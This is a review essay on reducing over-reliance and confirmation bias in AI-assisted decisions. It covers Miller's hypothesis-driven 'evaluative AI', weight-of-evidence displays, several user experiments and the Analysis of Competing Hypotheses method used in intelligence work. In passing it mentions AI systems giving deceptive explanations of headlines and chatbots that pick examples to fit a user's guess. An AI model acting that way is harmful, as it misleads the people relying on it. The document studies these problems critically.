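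Bluster stands for recommendation-driven support, in which the AI gives an answer and explains it. Prudence stands for hypothesis-driven support, in which the AI gives evidence for and against hypotheses without necessarily recommending one.

### Why a recommendation might cause fixation

Miller thinks that over-reliance and under-reliance both often involve fixation, which means looking for support for one hypothesis without considering others. A recommendation gives the user a hypothesis to fixate on, and the explanation gives reasons to believe it. Even a "why not" explanation mentions a rival hypothesis only to argue against it. If the AI predicts shock and the doctor wonders about pneumonia, she can find out why the AI rejected pneumonia, but not what evidence supports it. Miller thinks cognitive forcing has the same fault, because it only delays the AI's recommendation.

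The explanation is plausible, but Miller does not test it. It also accounts for only some cases of fixation, because people fixate on their own ideas too. Rudolph's fixated trainees had no AI, so removing an AI recommendation could not have helped them, but evidence against their diagnosis might have helped if they had looked at it.

### Following the user's own reasoning

Miller builds his proposal around five steps of abductive reasoning, in his broad sense of the term. These are the steps, with some of the help he suggests for each:

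| Step | What the user does | How the tool can help |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Notices something that needs explaining | Highlight unusual readings and make clear which data it uses |
| Generate hypotheses | Thinks of possible causes | Offer several likely ones without picking a winner |
| Judge plausibility | Looks for evidence that supports or undermines them | Give evidence for and against any hypothesis she selects, or compare two |
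| Resolve | Adopts the one that fits best, perhaps provisionally | Record the decision, the evidence and the rejected alternatives |
| Extend | Reopens the question when new evidence arrives | Bring her up to speed on the earlier decision |

The psychology comes from Data/Frame theory, which Gary Klein and colleagues developed by studying experts. A frame is a person's working account of a situation, such as a hypothesis, and the data are what the person observes and infers. A person's frame affects which data they look for, and the data can change the frame. A doctor who suspects shock checks the patient's lactate, while one who suspects pneumonia might order a chest X-ray. If the lactate is normal, the first doctor should revise her suspicion. In Miller's summary, people use intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few and then consider them one at a time, and good decision makers look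 for evidence for and against each.

Miller expects people to use an evaluative tool because it follows a process that comes naturally to them. But confirmation bias can be part of that process, since a frame that guides where people look can also steer them towards data that fit it. A tool that lets users work in their usual way will suit those who look for contrary evidence, but it may not lead others to look for it.

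Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It shows the doctor an image of the lesion, some details about the patient and seven possible diagnoses, with three in bold: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis. (Miller admits that these three are unlikely to appear together.) When she selects basal cell carcinoma, the tool lists the lesion's position on the back, its colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour as evidence against it. She can then select melanoma and see the evidence for and against that before making the final diagnosis herself.

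Highlighting three diagnoses may remind her of one she had overlooked, but it may also make her less likely to consider the other four, so the tool needs to highlight the right ones. Miller warns that giving a probability for each diagnosis could make users fixate on the top one. There is some evidence that a shortlist helps, however. Miller cites work by Mark Pfaff and colleagues in which visual tools for exploring options led to faster and more accurate decisions.

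Miller concedes that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too. He has seen expert board-game players pay little attention to an AI assistant's advice or its reasons. Evaluative AI also requires more of its users, so they may like it less. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, a 2025 clinical case study, repeats this concern. The approach also doesn't help users decide how much each outcome matters. For example, evidence for and against melanoma doesn't show how much a patient would mind an unnecessary biopsy.

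Miller therefore recommends it for medium- or high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore. A doctor treating a patient in shock may not have that time.

### Adding up the evidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the proposal into a working display. For each feature, the display shows the weight of evidence, a measure they trace to the statistician I. J. Good. For a hypothesis $h$ and a finding $x$,

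$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)} = \log \frac{P(h \mid x)}{P(\text{not } h \mid x)} - \log \frac{P(h)}{P(\text{not } h)}$$

The fraction on the left is the likelihood ratio. The right-hand side is the change in the log-odds of the hypothesis, which is why the weights of independent findings add up. Unlike a SHAP score, the weight compares how often a finding occurs with and without the disease, if the model has learned those frequencies correctly.

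Suppose the prior odds of a diagnosis are 1 to 3, and the patient has three findings with likelihood ratios of 4, 2 and 1/6. Using logarithms to base 2, their weights are +2, +1 and about −2.6. If the findings are independent among patients with the diagnosis and among those without it, the odds after all three are

$$\frac{1}{3} \times 4 \times 2 \times \frac{1}{6} = \frac{4}{9}$$

The probability is therefore about 31 per cent. The result is very different if the user reads only part of the evidence:

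| Findings the user takes into account | Probability of the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| All three | 31% |
| The two that support it | 73% |
| The one that counts against it | 5% |

Displaying both sides on the same screen is not enough, because a user may read only the supporting side. She then ends up fairly sure of a diagnosis that is probably wrong, even though everything she read was true. If she reads the contrary finding but gives it half its proper weight, she makes a smaller error and is left 52 per cent confident in the diagnosis.

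Discounting a finding can also be sensible. Le and colleagues let the user multiply each weight by a number $\gamma_i$ for how important she thinks the feature is:

$$\text{woe}(h) = \sum_i \gamma_i \times \text{woe}(h \mid x_i)$$

If a skin-cancer model has learned to treat dense hair as evidence, a clinician should set that feature's importance to zero. But a clinician who favours a diagnosis of melanoma could also set the importance of any finding against it to zero, believing that she was applying her expertise. A designer could reduce this risk by asking clinicians to set each feature's importance before showing them whether it counts for or against the diagnosis.

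The weights also leave out the prior odds. In the example, the weights add up to about +0.4, so the evidence as a whole slightly supports the diagnosis, but the diagnosis is still unlikely because it was unlikely to begin with. A screen that shows the weights also needs to show the base rate.

A less obvious problem arises with three or more hypotheses, because "not $h$" then lumps all the rivals together. Say that diagnoses A, B and C are equally likely, and a finding occurs in 60 per cent of patients with A, 80 per cent with B and 10 per cent with C. Among patients who don't have A, it occurs in 45 per cent, so the finding supports A and raises its probability from 33 to 40 per cent. But it raises B to 53 per cent. A doctor who suspects A and opens only the evidence for A will see a positive bar and no sign that B has overtaken it. Comparing A directly with B, as Miller's proposal allows,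 would show that the finding counts against A. (With several rivals, adding up the weights is also only approximate, because findings that are independent within each diagnosis may not be independent across a mixture of them.)

### House prices in Iowa

Le and colleagues tested the display on 302 people recruited online. Each person saw six features of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, such as age, location and quality of construction, and divided 100 per cent among low, medium and high price ranges. The model was wrong about six of the houses. One group saw the model's prediction and the weight of evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence but not the prediction. The hypothesis-driven group saw the evidence for all three price ranges and no prediction.

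| Support | Brier score | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 0.290 | 74% | 18% |
| Explanation only | 0.295 | 54% | 41% |
| Hypothesis-driven | 0.267 | 53% | 24% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a person's confidence in an answer and the result (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower scores are better. The hypothesis-driven group scored significantly better than the other two and took no longer. Even so, all three groups averaged worse than 0.25, the score for giving every answer a confidence of 50 per cent.

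Hiding the prediction seems to have been enough to reduce over-reliance, because the explanation-only group did as well on that measure as the hypothesis-driven group. But people who saw only the explanation had mostly become less likely to agree with the model at all. They agreed with it on 59 per cent of the houses it got right and 54 per cent of those it got wrong. With the recommendation, the figures were 82 and 74 per cent. The hypothesis-driven group agreed on 76 and 53 per cent, so it was much better at telling when the model was right. (These figures take over-reliance to mean giving the model's wrong answer, as Le and colleagues describe it in words. Their formula seems to count any wrong answer on those houses.)

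In a second experiment, 95 new participants explained their answers in writing. For all but two houses, those with hypothesis-driven support referred to the evidence more often than the other groups. When two price ranges had similar evidence, some participants noticed this and wrote that they found it hard to choose.

For one house, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. All participants chose medium, but the correct answer was high. They may have weighed the evidence fairly. All the evidence came from the same model, so its mistake made a medium price seem more likely than a high one, and comparing the two carefully would only have made participants more confident in the wrong answer.

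Neither experiment tested the choice that Miller wants to give users. Le and colleagues report that the hypothesis-driven group saw the evidence for every price range. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, writes that the screen showed some of the evidence by default, apparently the evidence for a low price. One participant also mentioned what the evidence was like "when it was at high", so people may have switched between price ranges themselves. But the paper does not report which ranges they opened, in what order, or what they believed beforehand, so it cannot show whether people open only the hypothesis they favour.

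### Evidence without its label

Participants in the explanation-only group could see that a house's age counted in favour of the model's answer, but not whether that answer was a low price or a high one. In the second experiment, people in this position often ignored the evidence and relied on the features of the house instead.

Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina had more success with explanations alone. Kornowicz reports that in their 2022 study, people who received an explanation without a recommendation made better decisions and learned more. Le and colleagues suggest that the answer was easier to work out from the explanation in that study. For example, people asked which of two meals contains more carbohydrate need almost no further reasoning if the explanation gives the carbohydrate content. Le and colleagues also mention that the AI in a cognitive-forcing study was always correct, and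 they seem to mean this one. If so, the study could not measure over-reliance, because people who worked out the AI's answer and accepted it were always right.

Wang and colleagues advise showing findings before predictions, but a feature attribution labelled with a diagnosis reveals the prediction. The house-price experiment suggests that people struggle to use the attribution if the label is hidden. Labelled evidence for every possible answer worked better.

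However, it does not hide the model's conclusion, since users can see which hypothesis has the strongest evidence. Neither study tests the order itself.

### Ships in restricted waters

The problems in the house-price experiment were all of the same kind and similarly difficult. *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition* (Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2025) varied the difficulty. Its 275 participants judged where a ship was heading and whether it might be fishing illegally, in which case they should send the Coast Guard. They made both judgements in six scenarios, two simple and four complex. The AI was right half the time.

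One group saw a single predicted goal with an explanation, and another saw a probability for each possible goal, also with an explanation. The hypothesis-driven group saw evidence for and against the possible goals but no prediction. To keep the evidence short, the system selected the observation that most strongly supported each goal and the one that most reduced its support.

Each scenario called for two judgements, which gives 12 comparisons of Brier scores with each of the other displays:

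| Hypothesis-driven support compared with | Significantly better | No clear difference | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single predicted goal | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| A probability for each goal | 3 | 9 | 0 |

The single prediction gave better results for the ship's destination in both simple scenarios, while the hypothesis-driven display did better in three of the four complex ones. This fits Miller's view that evaluative AI is for harder decisions. The pattern did not hold for the Coast Guard decision, where the single prediction did better in two complex scenarios. The hypothesis-driven display also clearly beat probabilities in only three of 12 judgements, a weaker result than the overall improvement in complex scenarios that Alshehri and colleagues emphasize.

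The hypothesis-driven group relied less on the AI's wrong predictions of the ship's destination, but made more mistakes when the AI was right. It worked faster than the group that saw probabilities. Alshehri and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the evidence to "validate their thinking" instead of evaluating every option. That would be close to confirmation bias, which the screen was designed to counter. The researchers did not record what participants thought before they saw the evidence, so this explanation remains a guess.

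Showing only the strongest observation on each side can also distort the overall weight of the evidence. In the earlier example with three findings, this would leave out the weaker of the two supporting findings, and a user who correctly combined the other two would put the probability of the diagnosis at 18 per cent instead of 31. A balanced display can therefore be misleading, because the evidence is often stronger on one side.

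### How much evidence is enough

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked whether recommendations make people accept a hypothesis on less evidence. Their 290 participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. In some sets the theme was absent, but some of the words misleadingly suggested it. The AI's outputs, generated in advance with GPT-4, were right 70 per cent of the time.

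The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates how well people distinguish real themes from false ones and how much evidence they require before saying "yes". If $H$ is the share of real themes that someone accepts, $F$ is the share of false ones and $Z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve, then

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

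Here $d'$ measures the ability to tell them apart and $c$ is the threshold. Compared with people who had no AI, the thresholds changed as follows:

| Support | Change in threshold |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and a tool for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Exploration without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

The largest change was a fall of 0.34 in the threshold for accepting a theme. With that change and no change in ability, someone who had accepted 70 per cent of real themes and 30 per cent of false ones would accept 81 per cent of the real themes and 43 per cent of the false ones. If half the themes were real, her accuracy would fall only from 70 to 69 per cent. In the experiment too, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. A study that measured only accuracy would miss the change,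 which could matter a great deal if saying "yes" meant accusing someone of a crime.

Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, but a lower threshold is not always worse. People working without AI were already reluctant to say "yes", so the recommendations may have moved them closer to neutral. The change is also not evidence of confirmation bias, because the experiment did not measure what participants believed beforehand.

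The case for hypothesis-driven support is also weaker than the abstract implies. People who used it had a threshold that did not differ significantly from that of people without AI, but the estimated gap between them and people given only a recommendation was just 0.10, which could be chance. They were also slower, averaging 48.5 seconds per judgement, compared with 28.9 for people given only a recommendation.

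For designers who hope to combine the two approaches, the most relevant group is the one that received a recommendation and could also explore alternatives. Its threshold for evidence fell about as far as that of people who saw only the recommendation, so being able to explore alternatives did little or nothing to restore the original standard once the AI had given an answer.

Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their "experts" were members of the public who knew more about this kind of puzzle. Knowledge predicted how well participants told real themes from false ones but did not affect their threshold. Forensic analysts or doctors, with years of practice in their own field, might respond differently.

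### When users choose what to open

Kornowicz let users choose which evidence to see. In his experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income. They had 20 facts about each person, including education, age, health and whether the person smoked. A simple model supplied the evidence, which the system showed as SHAP bars with a written summary. Participants in the evaluative group had to press one button to see evidence for a high income and another to see evidence against it.

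| Support | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence on both sides | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence behind two buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative group had the worst average, though the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Each person made only four estimates, so one bad guess could change their score considerably. The experiment does show how people used the buttons. Of the 91 people who had them, 57 opened both sides for every individual, usually within a few seconds of each other. This is mildly encouraging, because most people did not stop after reading one side.

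People who open the arguments on both sides may still not weigh them fairly. Kornowicz found that people with any kind of AI help mentioned fewer of the individual's characteristics when they described how they had decided. Those in the evaluative group mentioned 1.6 on average, compared with 3.1 among people without AI. They may have left some of the thinking to the AI, although someone who writes "I looked at the arguments" also has less reason to list each fact.

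Participants in the study also had little opportunity to show confirmation bias when choosing which evidence to open. There were only two possible answers, so evidence against a high income was evidence for a low one, and two clicks revealed all the evidence. Participants did not give an estimate before opening the evidence, so nobody can check whether those who opened only one side chose the side they already favoured.

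*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a web application for choosing between hypotheses in skin cancer diagnosis. The user uploads an image and selects one of seven diagnoses. The application marks features of the image and gives each a weight for or against that diagnosis, with five similar examples from the training data. On 140 test images, the models behind it were about as accurate as ordinary image classifiers. The researchers did not test it with users, but plan to seek experts' opinions.

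A doctor who suspects melanoma can select it, see mostly positive weights and stop. She has read the evidence for and against melanoma, but she does not know whether another diagnosis fits better, as with diagnosis B in the earlier example. To check, she would have to select as many as six other diagnoses, and she may skip the one she most needs to see because she considers it too unlikely. Confirmation bias could return in this way even if the tool presents each diagnosis even-handedly, because her choice of which diagnoses to check can leave her with a one-sided view.

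Giving users more control could worsen confirmation bias. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) proposes letting users intervene in how the AI extracts evidence, which hypotheses it retrieves and how it scores them. A dermatologist could use this to correct a model that had mistaken a hair for part of a lesion. But if she adjusts the scores until they match her opinion, the display will show her that opinion as if it were evidence, much as a chatbot does when it chooses examples to fit a user's guess.

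To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to ask users for their opinion before any evidence appears, record which hypotheses those users open, and compare the users with people who see the evidence for every hypothesis. The researchers would also need to include more than three hypotheses, since people can easily look through three.

One safeguard in Miller's research agenda addresses the problem directly. The user marks the findings that she thinks support her diagnosis, and the tool shows her the strongest evidence against it and other diagnoses that the same findings support. If she marked the finding that seemed to favour A, the tool would point her to B. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose basing such systems on formal models of argument, and they imagine combining several AI models with different sources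 and ways of reasoning. Models trained on different data would be less likely to share a mistake like the one that led every participant to the wrong house price.

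## Evidence layouts and prompts meant to reduce confirmation bias

Intelligence agencies taught their staff to compare rival hypotheses on paper before designers of explainable AI took up the problem. The best-known method is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed for US intelligence analysts. After the September 11 attacks and the invasion of Iraq, a 2004 US law required the use of structured techniques like ACH in intelligence work. Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the method "a surprisingly effective, proven process", but later controlled tests give little support for that description.

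### How Analysis of Competing Hypotheses works

The method has eight steps:

1. List every hypothesis worth considering.
2. List the evidence that bears on them.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Working across each row, rate how well the item fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
4. Strike out items that do not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
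5. Add up the negative ratings in each column and ignore the positive ones. The hypothesis with the least against it is provisionally the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would survive a different reading of a few critical items.
7. Report the conclusion.
8. Name future observations that would support or undermine it.

Suppose a neighbouring country's troops have gathered at the border, and an analyst has to judge whether this is an exercise, a bluff to win concessions or the start of an invasion. An invented matrix might look like this:

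| Evidence | Exercise | Bluff | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops have moved to the border | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| The government announced the move a month ago | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Soldiers are still going home on leave | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Field hospitals have received fresh blood | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Sum of negative ratings | −1 | 0 | −4 |

The first row drops out at step 4 because the troops' presence fits all three hypotheses equally well, so its likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1. An analyst who feared an invasion could easily have counted the troops and the blood as two pieces of evidence for one. By reading across the rows, she can see that only the blood distinguishes an invasion from the alternatives. The doctor who counted low oxygen as support for shock didn't make this comparison.

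At step 5 the analyst concludes that the troops are bluffing, because no evidence counts against that hypothesis. At step 6 she notices that if the blood delivery was routine, an exercise would fit the evidence as well as a bluff. At step 8 she might decide to watch for an offer of talks.

In principle, the method addresses all three points where confirmation bias can enter. The first step should widen the choice of hypotheses, the last should guide the search for new evidence, and the matrix should lead people to weigh the evidence more evenly.

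### What the count leaves out

The analyst chose "bluff" although no evidence favoured it over the other two hypotheses. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, object that the rule ignores evidence for a hypothesis, and they suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of Popper. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but most intelligence hypotheses concern particular events, and a single contrary report rarely rules one out.

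The ratings also need a link to probability. Say that +2 means the item had a 90 per cent chance of occurring under the hypothesis, 0 means 50 per cent, −1 means 30 and −2 means 10. If the items are independent under each hypothesis, the probabilities of the last three together are:

$$\text{exercise: } 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.243$$
$$\text{bluff: } 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.125$$
$$\text{invasion: } 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.009$$

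If all three hypotheses were equally likely to begin with, an exercise is therefore almost twice as likely as a bluff. The matrix does not include base rates, which affect these probabilities. If 70 per cent of such troop movements are exercises, 20 per cent bluffs and 10 per cent invasions, the probability of an exercise rises to 87 per cent.

Deleting rows can also lose information. Suppose an item of evidence had a 95 per cent chance of occurring under one hypothesis and an 80 per cent chance under another. An analyst might rate it +2 under both and delete the row. One such row makes little difference, but ten independent ones favouring the same hypothesis would multiply its odds relative to the other by more than 5.

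Heuer also values the method for the record it leaves of what analysts considered, and a US government handbook recommends it for large amounts of data. Mandel and colleagues say the handbook cites no evidence for this, and they dispute a 2017 review that called the evidence for the method highly credible.

None of that answers the objection about likelihood ratios. A better defence is that counting the evidence against a hypothesis is a reasonable shortcut when some of that evidence is close to decisive. If an observation would almost never occur under a hypothesis, ordinary amounts of supporting evidence can't make the hypothesis likely. In the example, applying either Bayes' rule or Heuer's rule leads to rejecting an invasion, and the results differ only for the two hypotheses with little evidence against them.

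British defence intelligence has partly met the objection by changing the method. Under its handbook, as described in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), analysts score how likely each item of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, then add up the scores. This keeps the supporting evidence, but Bayes' rule requires multiplying the likelihoods and including the base rates.

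### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Dhami and colleagues tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organization, who had 14 months' experience on average. They randomly assigned 25 of them to a half-day of ACH training and told them to use the method. The others could work however they liked and received the training afterwards.

The analysts had to work out which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and languages. They also knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. He was most likely a Conda, with a probability of 46 per cent by Bayes' rule if the facts are treated as independent.

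| | ACH | No set technique |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how diagnostic the facts were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Counted only evidence for a tribe | 1 of 25 | 4 of 20 |
| Counted only evidence against a tribe | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

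(The smaller totals leave out analysts whose answers did not allow the comparison.)

The training made analysts think harder about which facts were informative but did not help them find the right answer. Most of them also ignored Heuer's rule and counted evidence on both sides. Dhami and colleagues consider that an improvement, since it discards less information.

Neglecting the base rates was especially costly in this task:

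| Tribe | Share of population | Probability from the 12 facts alone | Probability with base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% |

An analyst who combined all 12 facts perfectly but forgot the population shares would have chosen Acanda, which is actually the least likely tribe.

Following Heuer's rule exactly would not have settled the question either. Suppose an analyst scores a fact +2 if 90 per cent of a tribe share it, +1 for 75 per cent, 0 for 40 to 60 per cent, −1 for 25 per cent and −2 for 10 per cent. All four tribes then total −7. If she removes the two facts that count against every tribe, Conda and Dengo tie at −3. If she scores 40 per cent as −1 instead, Conda wins. The instructions don't specify which percentages should get which score, which may be one reason 20 of the 25 ACH analysts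 ranked at least two tribes equal.

Mandel and colleagues analysed probability judgements from the same 50 people, so their paper is not an independent test. The ACH group's ratings of each fact's usefulness had an average correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the other analysts. Yet the ACH group's probability estimates were off by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Mandel and colleagues also compared how well the groups ranked the tribes, because ACH could be defended as a method for ranking hypotheses rather than estimating probabilities, and found little difference.

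The experiment is better evidence about accuracy than about confirmation bias. The analysts were given no reason to favour a tribe, so they had no prior belief to defend. The task also named all four hypotheses, so the method's first step, listing the hypotheses, added nothing. That step might help an analyst who would otherwise never have thought of a bluff, but this experiment could not have detected such a benefit.

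### Tests that began with a favoured hypothesis

Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, first led 24 professionals towards one hypothesis and then gave them evidence that pointed elsewhere. Half of the participants had experience of intelligence analysis. The researchers measured whether people who were more confident in their first hypothesis also read later evidence as more favourable to it. This is a good measure of biased weighing because the likelihood ratio of a new finding should not normally depend on how strongly someone already believes the hypothesis.

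According to Dhami and colleagues' summary, ACH reduced this bias in people without analysis experience but not in those with it, partly because the experienced group was less biased to start with. It did not make either group more willing to switch hypotheses. With so few participants, the difference between the groups is only suggestive.

Dhami and colleagues also describe work by Gregorio Convertino and colleagues, who studied nine three-person student teams, all using a collaborative version of the method. Every type of team showed confirmation bias, but the bias was stronger when members started with similar beliefs. This suggests that working with colleagues who disagree may reduce the bias more than the matrix does, although the study did not include teams working without the matrix.

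*Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) found no confirmation bias, whether or not people used the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect and rated evidence in the suspect's favour as more important. Those told to use ACH also failed to apply it properly. In another study, cited by Dhami and colleagues, army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. A computer could do the bookkeeping, but it would also apply the method's flawed count more reliably.

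### Evidence landscapes

A display can also change which evidence people notice without asking them to follow a procedure. Cook and Smallman (2008), in *Human Factors of the Confirmation Bias in Intelligence Analysis*, tested a "graphical evidence landscape" on naval personnel. Participants saw a hypothesis and eight pieces of evidence, each rated from 1 (least supportive) to 7 (most supportive). They picked the four most useful for evaluating the hypothesis and ranked them. One group read the evidence as text, while the other saw it arranged by rating along a horizontal axis, so that contrary evidence was visible in its own area.

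People who saw the landscape chose and ranked evidence in a less one-sided way, though they still favoured supporting evidence. The evidence was already on the screen, so the result does not show that people would look for contrary evidence themselves. It also does not show that they judged the hypothesis more accurately.

Chuanromanee and Metoyer (2022), in *A Crowdsourced Study of Visual Strategies for Mitigating Confirmation Bias*, adapted the task for 540 online participants. Their hypothesis was that a book proposal was strong or, for half of the participants, that it was weak. The evidence was balanced, with an average rating of almost exactly 4, the neutral point. These are the average ratings of the evidence people chose, weighted by how they ranked it:

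| Display | Average rating of chosen evidence |
|---|---|
| Text only | 4.90 |
| Colours for every rating | 4.77 |
| Red dots on contrary evidence only | 4.54 |
| Slider showing which way the chosen evidence leans | 4.66 |
| Small bars beside each item | 5.04 |
| Radar chart | 4.74 |

Only the red dots made a statistically significant difference, reducing the lean towards supporting evidence by about 40 per cent. Even this result is borderline after allowing for the five comparisons with text. None of the displays reproduced Cook and Smallman's landscape, so the weak results for the other displays do not contradict their earlier experiment.

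The instructions make the lean toward supporting evidence hard to interpret. Chuanromanee and Metoyer asked people to decide whether the hypothesis was true and to identify the evidence that supported their decision, so someone who thought the proposal was strong and picked its strengths was following instructions. The red dots may have worked by making some items look important, regardless of what people thought of those items. An AI system that used such dots would also have to identify contrary findings, and could direct attention to the wrong ones.

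*Mitigating Confirmation Bias through Hand-Drawing Videos* (Lin, Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared participants who saw finished bar charts with participants who saw videos of someone drawing the charts by hand. The videos helped people interpret the data accurately, even when the data conflicted with their beliefs. However, the study measured how accurately people read a chart, and a doctor could read a lactate chart correctly but still dismiss the result as a laboratory error.

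### Ha and Kim's debiasing strategies

Ha and Kim looked for debiasing strategies that either give users extra information or change how it is delivered, and tested several on their explainable AI interface. In their abstract, they report an effect only for "a priori information", which reduced confirmation bias.

They measured trust and bias, not the accuracy of users' decisions. The other main result was that written explanations produced more trust than visual ones and especially helped quick decision-makers evaluate the AI's outputs.

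More trust is an improvement only if the AI deserves it. The deceptive explanations of headlines in Danry and colleagues' study were also in written form. A designer who chose written explanations because users trusted them more would still need to check what happened when the AI was wrong.

### Considering the opposite

One prompt is to imagine how you would have responded if the same evidence had pointed the other way. In a 1984 experiment by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, this made people less inclined to discount evidence against their view. Dhami and colleagues recommend it as a better-tested alternative to ACH. The doctor who blames the laboratory for a normal lactate could ask whether she would have questioned the test if the result had been high. If not, she is applying a stricter standard to the finding she dislikes.

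This prompt differs from telling people to refute their guess, which had mixed results in the 2-4-6 task. People don't have to invent a counterexample, because the evidence is already there. But the prompt can only help with evidence they have seen. For the search itself, Dhami and colleagues mention showing people conflicting evidence before they start looking, which makes them search less for supporting evidence.

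In a 2015 study by Carey Morewedge and colleagues, people trained with a video game that measured their confirmation bias, explained it and gave them feedback as they practised. One session reduced the bias immediately, and the effect lasted at least two months.

An AI system could ask such questions while someone is making a decision. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) cites a study that, according to its title, found that people judged logic more accurately when AI explanations were phrased as questions than when they stated causes. This benefit is limited, because a question about an argument's logic would not expose a false premise, such as those in the valid but deceptive explanations of headlines.

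Adding critical questions to ACH gave a similar result. Pradeep Murukannaiah and colleagues trained 20 students to use either ordinary ACH software or a version that also prompted them for their premises and displayed questions about their arguments. Students who used the second version explored more completely and stated more of their assumptions. Dhami and colleagues note that it is unclear whether this would reduce confirmation bias or make judgements more accurate.

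An AI devil's advocate argues against the user. Sharma and colleagues' opposing chatbot did roughly this, and it led users to write more balanced essays but not to ask more balanced questions. In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, number triples chosen to disprove the user's guess helped less than random ones. A devil's advocate may have the same weakness, because the user's opinion still determines which evidence it presents.

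### When accuracy improved

Few of these interventions improved people's answers as well as their handling of evidence, but one change of wording did. Dhami and colleagues report a 2007 study in which people judged probabilities more accurately when the question stated the alternative, asking how likely something was "rather than not". Almost any interface could include this wording. It doesn't name a specific alternative, though, so a doctor asked about "shock rather than not shock" would still have to think of a clot in the lung herself.

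The largest gain in the tribe experiment came from adjusting the analysts' answers after they had finished. Each analyst's probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100 per cent, but the totals averaged 177 per cent with ACH and 154 per cent without. Mandel and colleagues replaced each analyst's figures with the nearest set that added up to 100 per cent. For example, answers of 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent would each be reduced by 5 points. This cut the average error from 23 points to 15 and removed nearly all of the difference between the groups. Averaging the corrected figures across all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points.

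Part of this gain would appear even if the answers were random, because averaging pulls every estimate towards 25 per cent. Someone who answered 25 per cent for each tribe would have been off by only 13.5 points, less than the typical analyst even after correction. But averaging also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which it could not do for random answers. The analysts had evidently extracted some real information from the 12 facts, and averaging their answers recovered more of it than training them in ACH did.
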